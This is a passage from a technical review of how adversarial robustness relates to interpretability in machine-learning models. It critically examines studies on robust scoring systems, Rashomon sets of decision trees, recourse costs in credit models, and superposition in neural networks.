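Moshkovitz and colleagues then checked how well real data meet these assumptions. They counted the examples one would have to remove from each of 13 datasets to separate the classes. Eight datasets needed no removals, and the other five required removing 3% to 32% of examples. The highest figure was for COMPAS, a set of records used to predict reoffending. In the version they used, 852 men have identical features. All are aged 26 to 46, with no juvenile record and more than three previous convictions. Within two years, 542 of them reoffended and 310 did not, so any classifier using only these features must misclassify at least 310 of them.

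They counted data as separated if r was at least 0.00001, which is a low standard. For a set of spam emails, r was about 0.00003, which protects against almost no change to the input.

Making the data linearly separable required removing a further 6.8% of examples on average. They concluded that the assumption is approximately correct for these datasets, but some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. On the bank data, removing 10% of the examples was enough, but only 11% of the clients had opened an account. Removing all the clients who had opened one would have left a single class, which is trivially separable.

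The margins were also small, with only five datasets above 0.01. On a set of car evaluations, γ was 0.003, which makes 1/γ² more than 100,000. The score BBM-RS found for that dataset had about nine terms. The theorem therefore can't explain why the algorithm finds short scores on most of these datasets.

They compared BBM-RS with ordinary trees, with LCPA, and with trees hardened using Chen and colleagues' worst-case splitting. They set both the shift τ and the hardened trees' budget to 0.05. They measured size by the number of splits in a tree or nonzero weights in a score, and robustness by the average smallest ℓ∞ change needed to reverse a correct prediction. BBM-RS produced the smallest model on nine datasets, was the hardest to attack or tied for hardest on 11, and came within three percentage points of the best accuracy on nine.

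Many of those ties are on datasets that contain only flags, where tree-based models usually score exactly 0.5 because of where they put the threshold. LCPA does worse there because it multiplies the flags by weights, so an attacker can shift every flag by a fraction, even though real flags can't change that way. The comparison is more meaningful on the five datasets below, where many of the features are numerical. Each cell gives size, accuracy and smallest attack.

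| Data | Ordinary tree | Hardened tree | LCPA | BBM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 15.2, 94%, 0.23 | 7.4, 94%, 0.29 | 6.0, 96%, 0.28 | 11.0, 96%, 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 31.2, 74%, 0.08 | 27.9, 73%, 0.08 | 6.0, 76%, 0.09 | 2.1, 65%, 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 20.3, 76%, 0.23 | 13.6, 79%, 0.31 | 11.9, 82%, 0.14 | 9.5, 82%, 0.32 |
| Radar signals | 11.3, 89%, 0.15 | 8.6, 92%, 0.25 | 17.9, 88%, 0.07 | 6.8, 86%, 0.28 |
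| Spam | 153.9, 92%, 0.00 | 72.3, 87%, 0.04 | 29.5, 88%, 0.02 | 5.6, 79%, 0.05 |

BBM-RS does best on the heart disease data, where it has the shortest model, needs the largest minimum change to its input to be fooled, and ties for accuracy. On the diabetes data, where 65% of the examples are positive, it is no more accurate than labelling everyone positive. On the spam data, it is 13 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary tree.

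The hardened trees provide more general evidence against the complexity hypothesis, which predicts that they would be larger than ordinary trees. They were smaller on 11 of the 13 datasets, and on 12 they were at most about one percentage point less accurate. The experimenters chose each method's depth limit for accuracy, so hardening may not account for the whole difference in size.

Varying the shift on the spam data suggests one reason. Without a shift, BBM-RS produced a score with 22.5 terms on average, and changes of 0.006 were enough to fool it. With a shift of 0.25, the score had 2.3 terms, and fooling it required changes of 0.33. BBM-RS stops adding conditions when none predicts the reweighted labels more than 51% of the time. A larger shift leaves fewer features that can do this, so the score becomes shorter because there is less to learn from the training data. Accuracy also fell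 on the tested datasets.

### Many good trees instead of one

Most data do not single out one best model. The Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one found:

$$\hat{\mathcal R}(t) = \{\,f : \text{obj}(f)\le \text{obj}(\hat f)+t\,\}$$

Here f̂ is the best model, obj is the training error plus a penalty for size, and t is a tolerance, typically equivalent to losing 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents the first method for listing the complete set for small trees. Hsu and colleagues used that method on six datasets, with trees at most five splits deep, and found about 100,000 to 1.5 million near-optimal trees for each. Listing them still takes an amount of memory that *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation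 for Decision Trees* describes as immense.

With so many trees available, some might be robust without any hardening. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2026), a companion paper by Hsu and others, tests this idea on seven measures of trustworthiness, including measures of robustness, fairness and privacy. The Rashomon set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat methods designed for the purpose. In many cases, one could therefore list the readable trees and pick a robust one instead of hardening a model.

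A tree that matches the best specialised method can still be vulnerable. In a separate experiment, Hsu and colleagues attacked each tree in the Rashomon sets of three datasets separately, letting the attacker flip one yes-no feature per example. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. As with the rule lists, how serious this is depends on what flipping a feature represents.

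### Switching trees after an attack

Hsu and colleagues propose using the whole set as a defence. When an institution discovers an attack on its current tree, it switches to another that is about as accurate. They call this reactive robustness. The hypothetical lender could keep one tree that starts with savings and another that uses only credit cards and years in the job. An applicant who borrows $200 for a day may fool the first tree but not the second.

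Switching helps only if the trees disagree. If S′ is the attacked data, f̂ the attacked tree and f its replacement, then

$$\left|\text{error}_{S'}(f)-\text{error}_{S'}(\hat f)\right| \le \text{disagreement}_{S'}(f,\hat f)$$

where the disagreement is the share of attacked inputs on which the two trees give different answers. If the attack raises the first tree's error to 60% and the second disagrees with it on 10% of the inputs, the second tree's error is still at least 50%.

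In the experiments, attacks on the best tree did less damage to trees that disagreed with it more often on clean data. The rank correlation between disagreement and accuracy under attack was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. On the other two, some trees withstood the attack even though they made the same predictions as the attacked tree on every clean example. Evidently, two trees can use different rules to reach the same predictions on all the test data.

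The same effect has a formula for linear models. An attack of ℓ2 size η on a model with weights ŵ lowers the margin of another model, with unit-length weights w, by η cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and ŵ. The loss is η/2 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

Hsu and colleagues tested ten image classifiers that first identify named attributes of an animal and then use them to predict its species. PGD attacks on one model reduced its accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% on the same images. Switching to one of those nine therefore recovered, on average, about 18 of the 53 percentage points lost. The ten models share most of their network, which may limit how different they can be.

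An attacker might instead look for changes that fool several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues tried this on up to ten deliberately dissimilar trees, using an exhaustive search that takes exponentially longer as trees are added. The best, average and worst accuracy under attack all rose with the number of trees, because few changes fool ten different trees. This helps a lender that rotates its trees unpredictably, but one that switches once and keeps the new tree is exposed again as soon as the attacker learns how that tree works.

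Each tree in the rotation is still as easy to read, but applicants now need to know which one decided their case. Someone refused for low savings in March might find that the tree used in April doesn't consider savings.

### The cost in leaked training data

A small tree reveals little about the people whose records trained it. Hsu and colleagues prove that the information it carries about its training data grows at most in proportion to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. They prove this by counting the possible trees. With 20 yes-no features and four leaves, their count is about 5 million, so a single tree conveys at most 22 bits. A hundred training records with those features contain 2,000 bits. Two hundred such trees could in principle convey about 4,500 bits, more than the records contain.

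Hsu and colleagues tested the danger by training Rashomon sets on 100 records and giving DRAFT, a program that reconstructs the training data of a random forest, up to 200 of the trees. Reconstruction error fell as DRAFT received more trees and was lower with dissimilar trees than with similar ones, so the diversity that blocks attacks also reveals more about the records. For each percentage point that reconstruction error fell, accuracy under attack rose by about two points on the COMPAS data and about one on FICO, a set of credit applications.

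They also compared the trees with the fewest leaves to those with the most. A single small tree leaked less than a single large one, which is consistent with the theorem, but a large enough collection of small trees leaked more than an equally large collection of big ones. They suggest that small trees may differ more in structure and so together cover the data better.

A second, more reassuring theorem shows that if K of n training records change, every tree in the old Rashomon set stays in the new one as long as the tolerance rises by 2K/n. In experiments that changed 6% of the records and left the tolerance alone, more than 80% of the trees remained. Publishing the set for a large dataset should therefore reveal little about whether any one person's record was in it. The reconstruction experiments do not show how much a lender with 30,000 past applicants would leak, because they used only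 100 records, where replacing one requires raising the tolerance by 2 percentage points.

The leak occurs only when outsiders see the trees, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that institutions keep a diverse set of trees internally and disclose few of them. That advice is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for choosing a readable model. A lender that shows applicants the tree behind each decision discloses another tree from the set every time it switches to a new one.

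## Robust credit models and the cost of counterfactual explanations

Robustness and interpretability come closest to contradicting each other when the explanation is a counterfactual. A counterfactual gives a rejected applicant recourse if she can act on it. If a refusal stays the same under every change of size ε or less, no counterfactual exists within that range, so her recourse must involve a change larger than ε.

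The definition requires only this minimum, so if the shortest route to approval is already longer than ε, hardening need not lengthen it. Adversarial training also uses the true labels, so for an applicant who would repay, it favours approving her actual record and every record within ε of it. Only applicants who would default should therefore face a longer route. Experiments are needed to show whether real hardened models lengthen recourse by more than this, and for whom.

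### The distance to approval

Suppose the hypothetical lender uses a linear model and approves anyone whose score, w·x + b, is at least zero. The shortest route to approval, measured in ℓ2, has length

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

The model has two features, savings in units of $5,000 and time in the job in units of four years. Their weights are 1.6 and 1.2, so the weight norm is 2. An applicant who scores −1 is therefore 0.5 from the approval boundary. The smallest change that would get her approved is $2,000 more in savings (0.4 units) and about 14 more months in the job (0.3 units).

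As earlier sections showed, an ℓ∞ attacker lowers a linear model's margin in proportion to its weights, so adversarial training tends to shrink them. Suppose that hardening reduces the weights to 0.64 and 0.48, which have a norm of 0.8. If the applicant still scores −1, she is now 1.25 from approval and needs $5,000 and three more years in her job. The hardening was not needed to make her refusal robust to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Under the original model, an attacker who raised both features by 0.3 would have added only 0.84 to her score, less than the 1 she needed for approval.

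Her route is longer only because her score stayed at −1 while the weights shrank. If hardening had shrunk b by the same factor as the weights, her score would have shrunk too, and the boundary would not have moved:

| | Standard model | Hardened, score unchanged | Hardened, everything shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Weight norm | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Distance to approval (score 0) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
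| Distance to a score of 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The last row matters because some recourse methods aim for a chosen score above the pass mark. These methods would give a higher cost for the model in the last column, even though its decision boundary has not moved.

### Cost and validity on three datasets

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured what hardening does to recourse. They used the German credit data, Adult (48,842 people, with a model predicting whether each earns more than $50,000) and a version of COMPAS with 18,876 defendants, where the favourable outcome is bail. On each dataset they trained logistic regression models and small neural networks with eight budgets from 0 to 0.3. They then generated recourse with four methods:

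- SCFE, which Wachter and others introduced, follows the gradient towards a target score and penalises distance from the original input.
- C-CHVAE searches among the compressed codes of a generative model, so that its suggestions resemble real records.
- Growing Spheres tries random points in a sphere around the input and adjusts the sphere's size until it finds a nearby point with the other outcome.
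- ROAR looks for recourse that will still work if the model changes. (It has no connection with the Remove and Retrain test.)

Cost was the average ℓ2 distance between the input and the suggested record, and validity was the share of suggestions that produced the favourable outcome. Costs rose with the training budget on all three datasets and were always higher than for the standard model. Validity fell, reaching zero on average for budgets above 0.2. Making the network deeper or wider did not change the pattern on Adult, where this was tested at a budget of 0.3.

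The direction of the effect is consistent across datasets and methods, but there are reasons to be cautious about its size. If every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.3 is very large. For savings between $0 and $50,000, it lets an attacker misstate the figure by $15,000, which is more than most lenders would need to protect against.

A validity of zero can also mean several things. The hardened model may simply favour the larger class, as Gerlach and colleagues warned. In Adult, predicting a low income for everyone gives an accuracy under attack of about 75% and leaves no recourse at all. Alternatively, a route may exist that the method missed. Krishna and colleagues limited the resources available to each search, and SCFE can miss a route even without such a limit. For a linear model, the change that SCFE suggests is

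$$\zeta = \frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

where f(x) is the current score, s is the target score and λ is the strength of the distance penalty. (Krishna and colleagues print an extra factor of λ in the linear formula, apparently by mistake, and leave it out of the version for neural networks.) Take the applicant who scores −1, with s = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Under the standard model the suggested change brings her to 0.07, and she is approved. Under the hardened model with her score unchanged, it brings her to −0.05, and she is refused again. The same settings give valid recourse in one case and invalid recourse in the other, though raising the target to 0.16 would have been enough to fix it.

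The formula for average cost does not exclude failed suggestions either, so at the largest budgets the average may mostly reflect how far a search had gone when it stopped. Krishna and colleagues also do not separate people the model rightly refused from those it refused by mistake, for whom a longer route to approval is a harm with no benefit.

### What the theorems establish

Krishna and colleagues also derive bounds on the difference in cost. For a very wide neural network and SCFE, the bound is

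$$\bigl|\,\lVert\zeta_{\text{standard}}\rVert_2-\lVert\zeta_{\text{robust}}\rVert_2\,\bigr| \le \frac{1}{\lVert g_{\text{standard}}\rVert_2}+\frac{1}{\lVert g_{\text{robust}}\rVert_2}$$

where g is each model's input gradient. In the lender's example, with gradients of norm 2 and 0.8, the costs differ by 0.75 and the bound is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75. The two terms on the right are the two costs themselves, or upper estimates of them. The theorem therefore amounts to saying that two lengths differ by no more than their sum, which is true of any two lengths. It would hold equally well if hardening made recourse cheaper.

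The bounds for linear models and for C-CHVAE rest on the same step. The linear bound also uses a limit, Δ, on how far adversarial training can move the weights:

$$\Delta = N\eta\left(\lVert x\rVert_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\right)$$

for N rounds of training with learning rate η on d features. At ε = 0 the two models are identical, yet Δ is still Nη‖x‖₂. Krishna and colleagues report that their measured differences fell within the bounds, but bounds this loose would be hard to violate.

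Another theorem states that the standard linear model's recourse is at least as likely to succeed as the hardened model's if the standard model gives sufficiently similar scores to the two suggested records. But the proof starts from this conclusion and loosens the inequality to derive the condition, so it does not show that the condition guarantees the conclusion. A counterexample has one feature, with weight 1 in the standard model and 2 in the hardened one, and both methods suggest x = 1. The standard model gives the two suggestions identical scores, which satisfies the condition, but it assigns its suggestion a 73% probability of success while the hardened model assigns 88%. The case for a trade-off in recourse therefore depends on the experiments.

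### Longer routes to more plausible records

The nearest counterfactual is not always a useful explanation. Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, argue that a good counterfactual differs from an adversarial example by being realistic and unambiguous. For example, a one-bedroom house with six bathrooms is an unrealistic counterfactual for a homeowner who wants a higher price, and a record exactly on the decision boundary is an ambiguous one.

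The method adapts an existing attack that changes one influential feature at a time, continuing until a group of neural networks assigns the altered input to the target class with high confidence. The realism score compares how well two other networks, one trained on the target class and one on the original class, can reconstruct the result. Lower scores are better. Compared with the original attack, the adapted version scored better on realism but roughly doubled the average ℓ1 size of the change. On breast cancer data, the score fell from 1.06 to 0.89 and the change grew from 1.23 to 2.57. On Boston house prices, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.85 and the change grew from 0.72 to 1.47.

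Adversarial training had a similar effect. In a test on handwritten digits, Schut and colleagues found that it made counterfactuals more realistic and less sparse.

The three points used earlier show why cost and realism can rise together. The simple rule approves anything with y of at least 0.15, while the robust tree approves anything with x between −0.5 and 0.5. For the negative example at (1, 0), with the positive one at (0, 0.3):

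| | Simple rule | Robust tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest approved point | (1, 0.15) | (0.5, 0) |
| Cost of reaching it | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Its distance from the real positive example | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The robust tree's counterfactual is more than three times as far from the original input as the simple rule's, but it is much closer to a truly positive input. The simple rule's counterfactual is hardly different from a negative example. Hardening will therefore appear to make explanations worse if a study measures only the distance from the original input, and better if it measures only the distance to a truly positive one.

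Researchers who work with images have mostly looked at the second. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) proposes attacking hardened photo classifiers to produce explanations. Nobody has to act on a counterfactual photograph, so its distance from the original matters less than whether it shows a person which features the classifier uses.

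### Digits and house prices compared

In *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) compared the plausibility of counterfactuals on MNIST digit images and on tabular data for California house prices, which had eight features. For each dataset, Senthilkumar trained one standard network and three hardened ones, all with a single hidden layer. The method for generating counterfactuals favours inputs that are typical of the target class according to the network itself, so the results reflect what the network has learned rather than a separate generative model's estimate of what is realistic.

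Implausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest neighbours in the target class, so lower is better. Senthilkumar measured it just past the decision boundary, where the network gives the target class a probability above 0.5, and again much further on, where the search settles at a point that is highly typical of the class according to the network.

| Data and training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (ε = 0.2) | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
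|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 98.1% | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits, 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, standard | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing, 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, 0.1 | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing, 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

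The two datasets use different measures of distance, so results can be compared only within a dataset. On the digits, hardened networks did better at both stopping points, with a large improvement beyond the boundary. On the housing data, hardening lowered implausibility at the boundary by up to 29% but raised it beyond the boundary. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the network's learned representation of a typical example away from the real data, and cites the much larger loss of clean accuracy on housing as a sign of this.

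The result at the boundary is more relevant to recourse, because an applicant wants to know how to be approved, not how to become the model's ideal borrower. On that reading, the tabular result is more encouraging than it first appears. However, the study does not report how far each counterfactual lay from its starting point, so it cannot show how much larger a change the extra plausibility required.

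The study is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, so it should carry less weight than a peer-reviewed paper. It covers one small architecture per dataset. Its repeated runs explained different inputs, so the reported spread may reveal little about how results would vary between newly trained networks. Senthilkumar also acknowledges that distance to neighbours may be a poor measure of plausibility for tabular data, whose features are of different types. The result for digits agrees with a larger body of work on images, but the housing result is a single observation that needs to be repeated before anyone generalises it to credit models.

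### Real change or gaming

A counterfactual explanation that involves larger changes may also be more useful to an applicant. In the lender's decision tree, she could get approved by borrowing $200 for a day, which would not make her any more likely to repay. If hardening the model makes such tricks insufficient, the remaining ways to get approved may require her to improve her finances.

But distance alone does not distinguish the two cases. In the linear example, hardening kept the same features and relative weights, but required the applicant to make a change two and a half times as large. Someone with a rich relative can borrow $5,000 for a day almost as easily as $2,000, while saving the larger amount takes an honest applicant much longer. Such hardening could therefore penalise honest applicants more than dishonest ones.

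A lender can reduce the problem by giving each feature its own budget, as GROOT does for trees. In a linear model, the attacker then lowers the margin by

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,|w_i|$$

If the lender allows for $500 of misstated savings but checks job records with employers, it can set the budget to 0.1 for savings and zero for job time. Adversarial training then directly penalizes only the savings weight. Recourse through time in the job need not become harder, although retraining could still shift the job-time weight or the pass mark. A single ℓ∞ budget for all features would also train the model against false job times, even though the lender verifies them.

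In security, the person affected by the decision usually has no claim to easy recourse. Someone who writes a malicious program also wants to know the smallest change that gets it past a detector, and the defender wants that change to be large. The trade-off matters there mainly for false alarms, such as when a spam filter keeps blocking a legitimate company's emails.

### Evidence from tabular, security and text models

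Cresswell claims that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for data other than images, but he reports no experiment of his own to support this. He cites a 2025 article by Zhou and others in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* which, judging by its title, is about improving the explainability of adversarially trained convolutional networks. Such networks mostly process images, so the article seems an odd source for a claim about other kinds of data. For the related claim that robust features need not match what people perceive, he cites two works on attacking reading comprehension and speech recognition systems. A successful attack shows that a standard model is vulnerable, but not how hardening affects its explanations.

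The claim is still plausible. A sensible perturbation budget is as hard to set for sentences as for tables, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Training against the wrong set of changes could teach a model to ignore a word or column that matters. Its explanations might then describe the model faithfully but make no sense to a reader.

Chalasani and colleagues found that hardened models had sparser attributions on mushroom and spam data. This is the most direct evidence on explanations of hardened tabular models, and it suggests that hardening makes them easier to explain, at least in that the explanations are shorter. But a sparse explanation need not be faithful. A spam filter's explanation could become shorter by omitting the words that determined the classification.

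Intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic, would be straightforward to test. Researchers could train standard and hardened versions on the same records, limiting the adversarial changes to those an attacker could make without breaking the connection. They could then plant a known signal, as Shah and colleagues did with image blocks, and check whether each version's explanations highlight it. A second test could check whether the explanations help analysts tell real attacks from false alarms when deciding which alerts to investigate, as faithful explanations should.

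## Features and circuits inside adversarially trained networks

Saliency maps and counterfactuals do not show how a network works internally. According to one theory, adversarial examples and the difficulty of reverse-engineering a network have the same cause. If so, adversarial training should make a network easier to reverse-engineer.

### Superposition and interference

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called activations. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and much of the research on mechanisms assumes that a network represents each thing it recognises, such as a cat's ear, as a direction in that space. Researchers call these directions features, which is a different use of the word from the pixels and table columns of earlier examples. If feature j has direction vⱼ, of length 1, and is present with strength aⱼ, the activations are

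$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can store more than n features if it lets their directions overlap, and this is superposition. It works well when each feature is absent from most inputs, because few of the overlapping features are then present together. The cost appears when a later layer reads a feature. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

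$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature itself. The second is interference, the sum of what all the other features contribute through their overlaps.

Suppose that 100 other features each overlap an "ear" feature by 0.05, and that the network treats any ear reading below 0.3 as zero. A photograph without ears contains four of those features at full strength, which gives a reading of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, and the network rightly ignores it. An attacker then raises all 100 features by 0.08. This adds 100 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4, the reading climbs to 0.6, and the network registers an ear. Under the same limit, raising the ear feature directly would have added only 0.08. (A real attacker changes pixels, and has to find a change that moves the features in this way.)

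How much an attacker gains depends on how crowded the layer is. If 100 features spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the squares of one feature's overlaps with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker who can change the feature strengths by an ℓ2 size of ε can then move that feature's reading by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i (v_j\cdot v_i)^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{5}\approx 2.2\,\varepsilon$$

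compared with ε if nothing overlapped. The squared error grows fivefold, in line with the number of features per dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied the effect in small artificial networks, reports this pattern. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The study predicts that robust models will perform worse, because they have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. It makes no firm claim about real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that do without superposition.

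Superposition also makes a network harder to interpret. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, a single neuron helps represent many features and responds to unrelated inputs. Less superposition would therefore make a network both more robust to attack and easier to interpret.

### Attacks that exploit the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks use interference, in networks simple enough that they knew every feature. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress the list into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers can recompute the correct answer after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

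Four classes in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let "cat" point right, "dog" up, "truck" left and "ship" down. Truck is the exact opposite of cat, so evidence for a truck cancels evidence for a cat. The attacker may change each entry by 0.15:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
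| Scores with four dimensions | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Scores with two dimensions | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.70 | −0.75 |

The evidence in the altered input still favours "cat", and a network with a dimension for every class classifies it correctly. The two-dimensional network outputs "dog" because the attacker added a little evidence for a truck, a change that would look irrelevant to anyone inspecting the input.

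For a linear network of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues derived the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where W_e is the matrix that squeezes the input and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. PGD, which has no access to this formula, found nearly the same attacks. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any budget they tried.

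Real image classifiers fit the account less closely. The experiments used vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, trained with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When that layer had two dimensions for CIFAR10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the eight classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions in the layer, the correlation was 0.16, so most of what those attacks did must have had another source, possibly overlaps in earlier layers. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 58.7% on unattacked images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional networks.

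Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They leave the effect of adversarial training on features to later research.

### Less superposition after adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, did study that effect. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

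$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

The ReLU turns negative values into zero, and a negative b suppresses small false readings, as the threshold of 0.3 did in the ear example. Each learned feature's column of W has a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of features, and dividing it by 20 gives the number of features per dimension. The model stores more features when they are rarer in the data.

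Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models at different levels of sparsity, then trained new, hardened ones on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The attacks could change an input by up to 10% of its size, measured by the ℓ2 norm. The hardened models stored fewer features per dimension than standard models at the same level of sparsity. In the pair that Gorton and Lewis examined most closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model as in the hardened one.

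The arrangement of the features mattered as well as their number. Hardened models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, and vulnerability fell where the features settled into opposite pairs. Exact opposites do little harm in these models because when one feature is present, it pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero. The main results should also be read with caution because they rely on a one-step attack, the same kind used in training.

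Real networks don't come with a list of their features, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In a common version, the strengths z and the reconstruction x′ are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=\sum_i z_i d_i$$

and training minimizes ‖x − x′‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Another version, TopK, simply keeps the k largest strengths. Ideally, each dictionary direction dᵢ corresponds to one feature of the network, and a person can work out what it means by looking at the inputs that activate it.

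Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ResNet-18 image classifiers that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For a given number of active dictionary entries, the SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately in the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it.

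If hardening makes a layer's activations vary in fewer directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) will reconstruct them more easily even if there was never any superposition. For example, an SAE could perfectly reconstruct a layer that gives the same output for every image, but that output would contain no information about the image. Hardened ImageNet networks are less accurate on clean images, so some loss of information is plausible.

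PGD raised the average number of active SAE features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. This second result bears more directly on interference, because the number should rise if the attack works by slightly changing many features at once. However, a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

### Which features the hardened model drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to find out which features disappear. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong, with values up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values up to 0.2. The weak features represented non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the hardened model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

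The match is perfect, but the design of the data made that nearly certain. The attack budget was again 10% of the average input size, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. That is about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can have, so the attacker can always erase or invent one. The weak features also have very little effect on the model's loss. Ignoring one adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, while ignoring a strong one adds up to 36. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features an attacker can overwrite when losing them barely increases the loss. Real non-robust features, however, can be valuable, as the weak features in the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues were.

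Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity because the two kinds of training give different results there. Both models drop most features when these appear in at least 30% of inputs, and keep all of them when they appear in 2% or fewer. In an earlier test with features of equal strength, the hardened model also dropped more features than the standard one within the chosen range, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on making some features weak.

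The 30 surviving features still outnumber the 20 dimensions, so some superposition remains. But 20 dimensions can hold 20 opposite pairs, or 40 features, without harmful overlap. The hardened model seems to have used this arrangement, since each surviving feature's total overlap with the others was close to −1, the value it would have with one exact opposite and no other overlaps.

### Feature purification

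Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that adversarial training mostly cleans the features a network already has rather than removing whole features. They assume that each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, all at right angles to one another. Ideally, each neuron would respond to one pattern. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network instead leaves many neurons with a large weight on one pattern and tiny weights on the rest, which they call a dense mixture.

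Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.01 on each of the others. A clean image contains 25 of the other patterns at a strength of 0.2, with random signs. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 0.01 × 0.2 × √25 = 0.01. An attacker who adds 0.002 to every pattern, a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.2, raises the neuron's input by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.2, so the neuron reacts as if its own pattern were present.

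This resembles interference but has a different cause. The patterns in this model don't outnumber the dimensions, so the network doesn't need to pack them together, and Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the mixtures to gradient descent itself. A network can therefore be vulnerable without a shortage of dimensions, which supports Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability.

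Allen-Zhu and Li trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, on CIFAR10 and compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. They report that most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 or more. Yet ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, while its clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%. The comparison somewhat favours their account, because adversarial training started from the finished standard network and so began with its features.

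For someone reading a network neuron by neuron, purification is good news, since what remains in each neuron is closer to a single pattern. It also fits part of the complexity hypothesis. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that no linear classifier can withstand these attacks, even when a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly. The robust network has to cut off weak signals, using a function of the form

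$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u-b)$$

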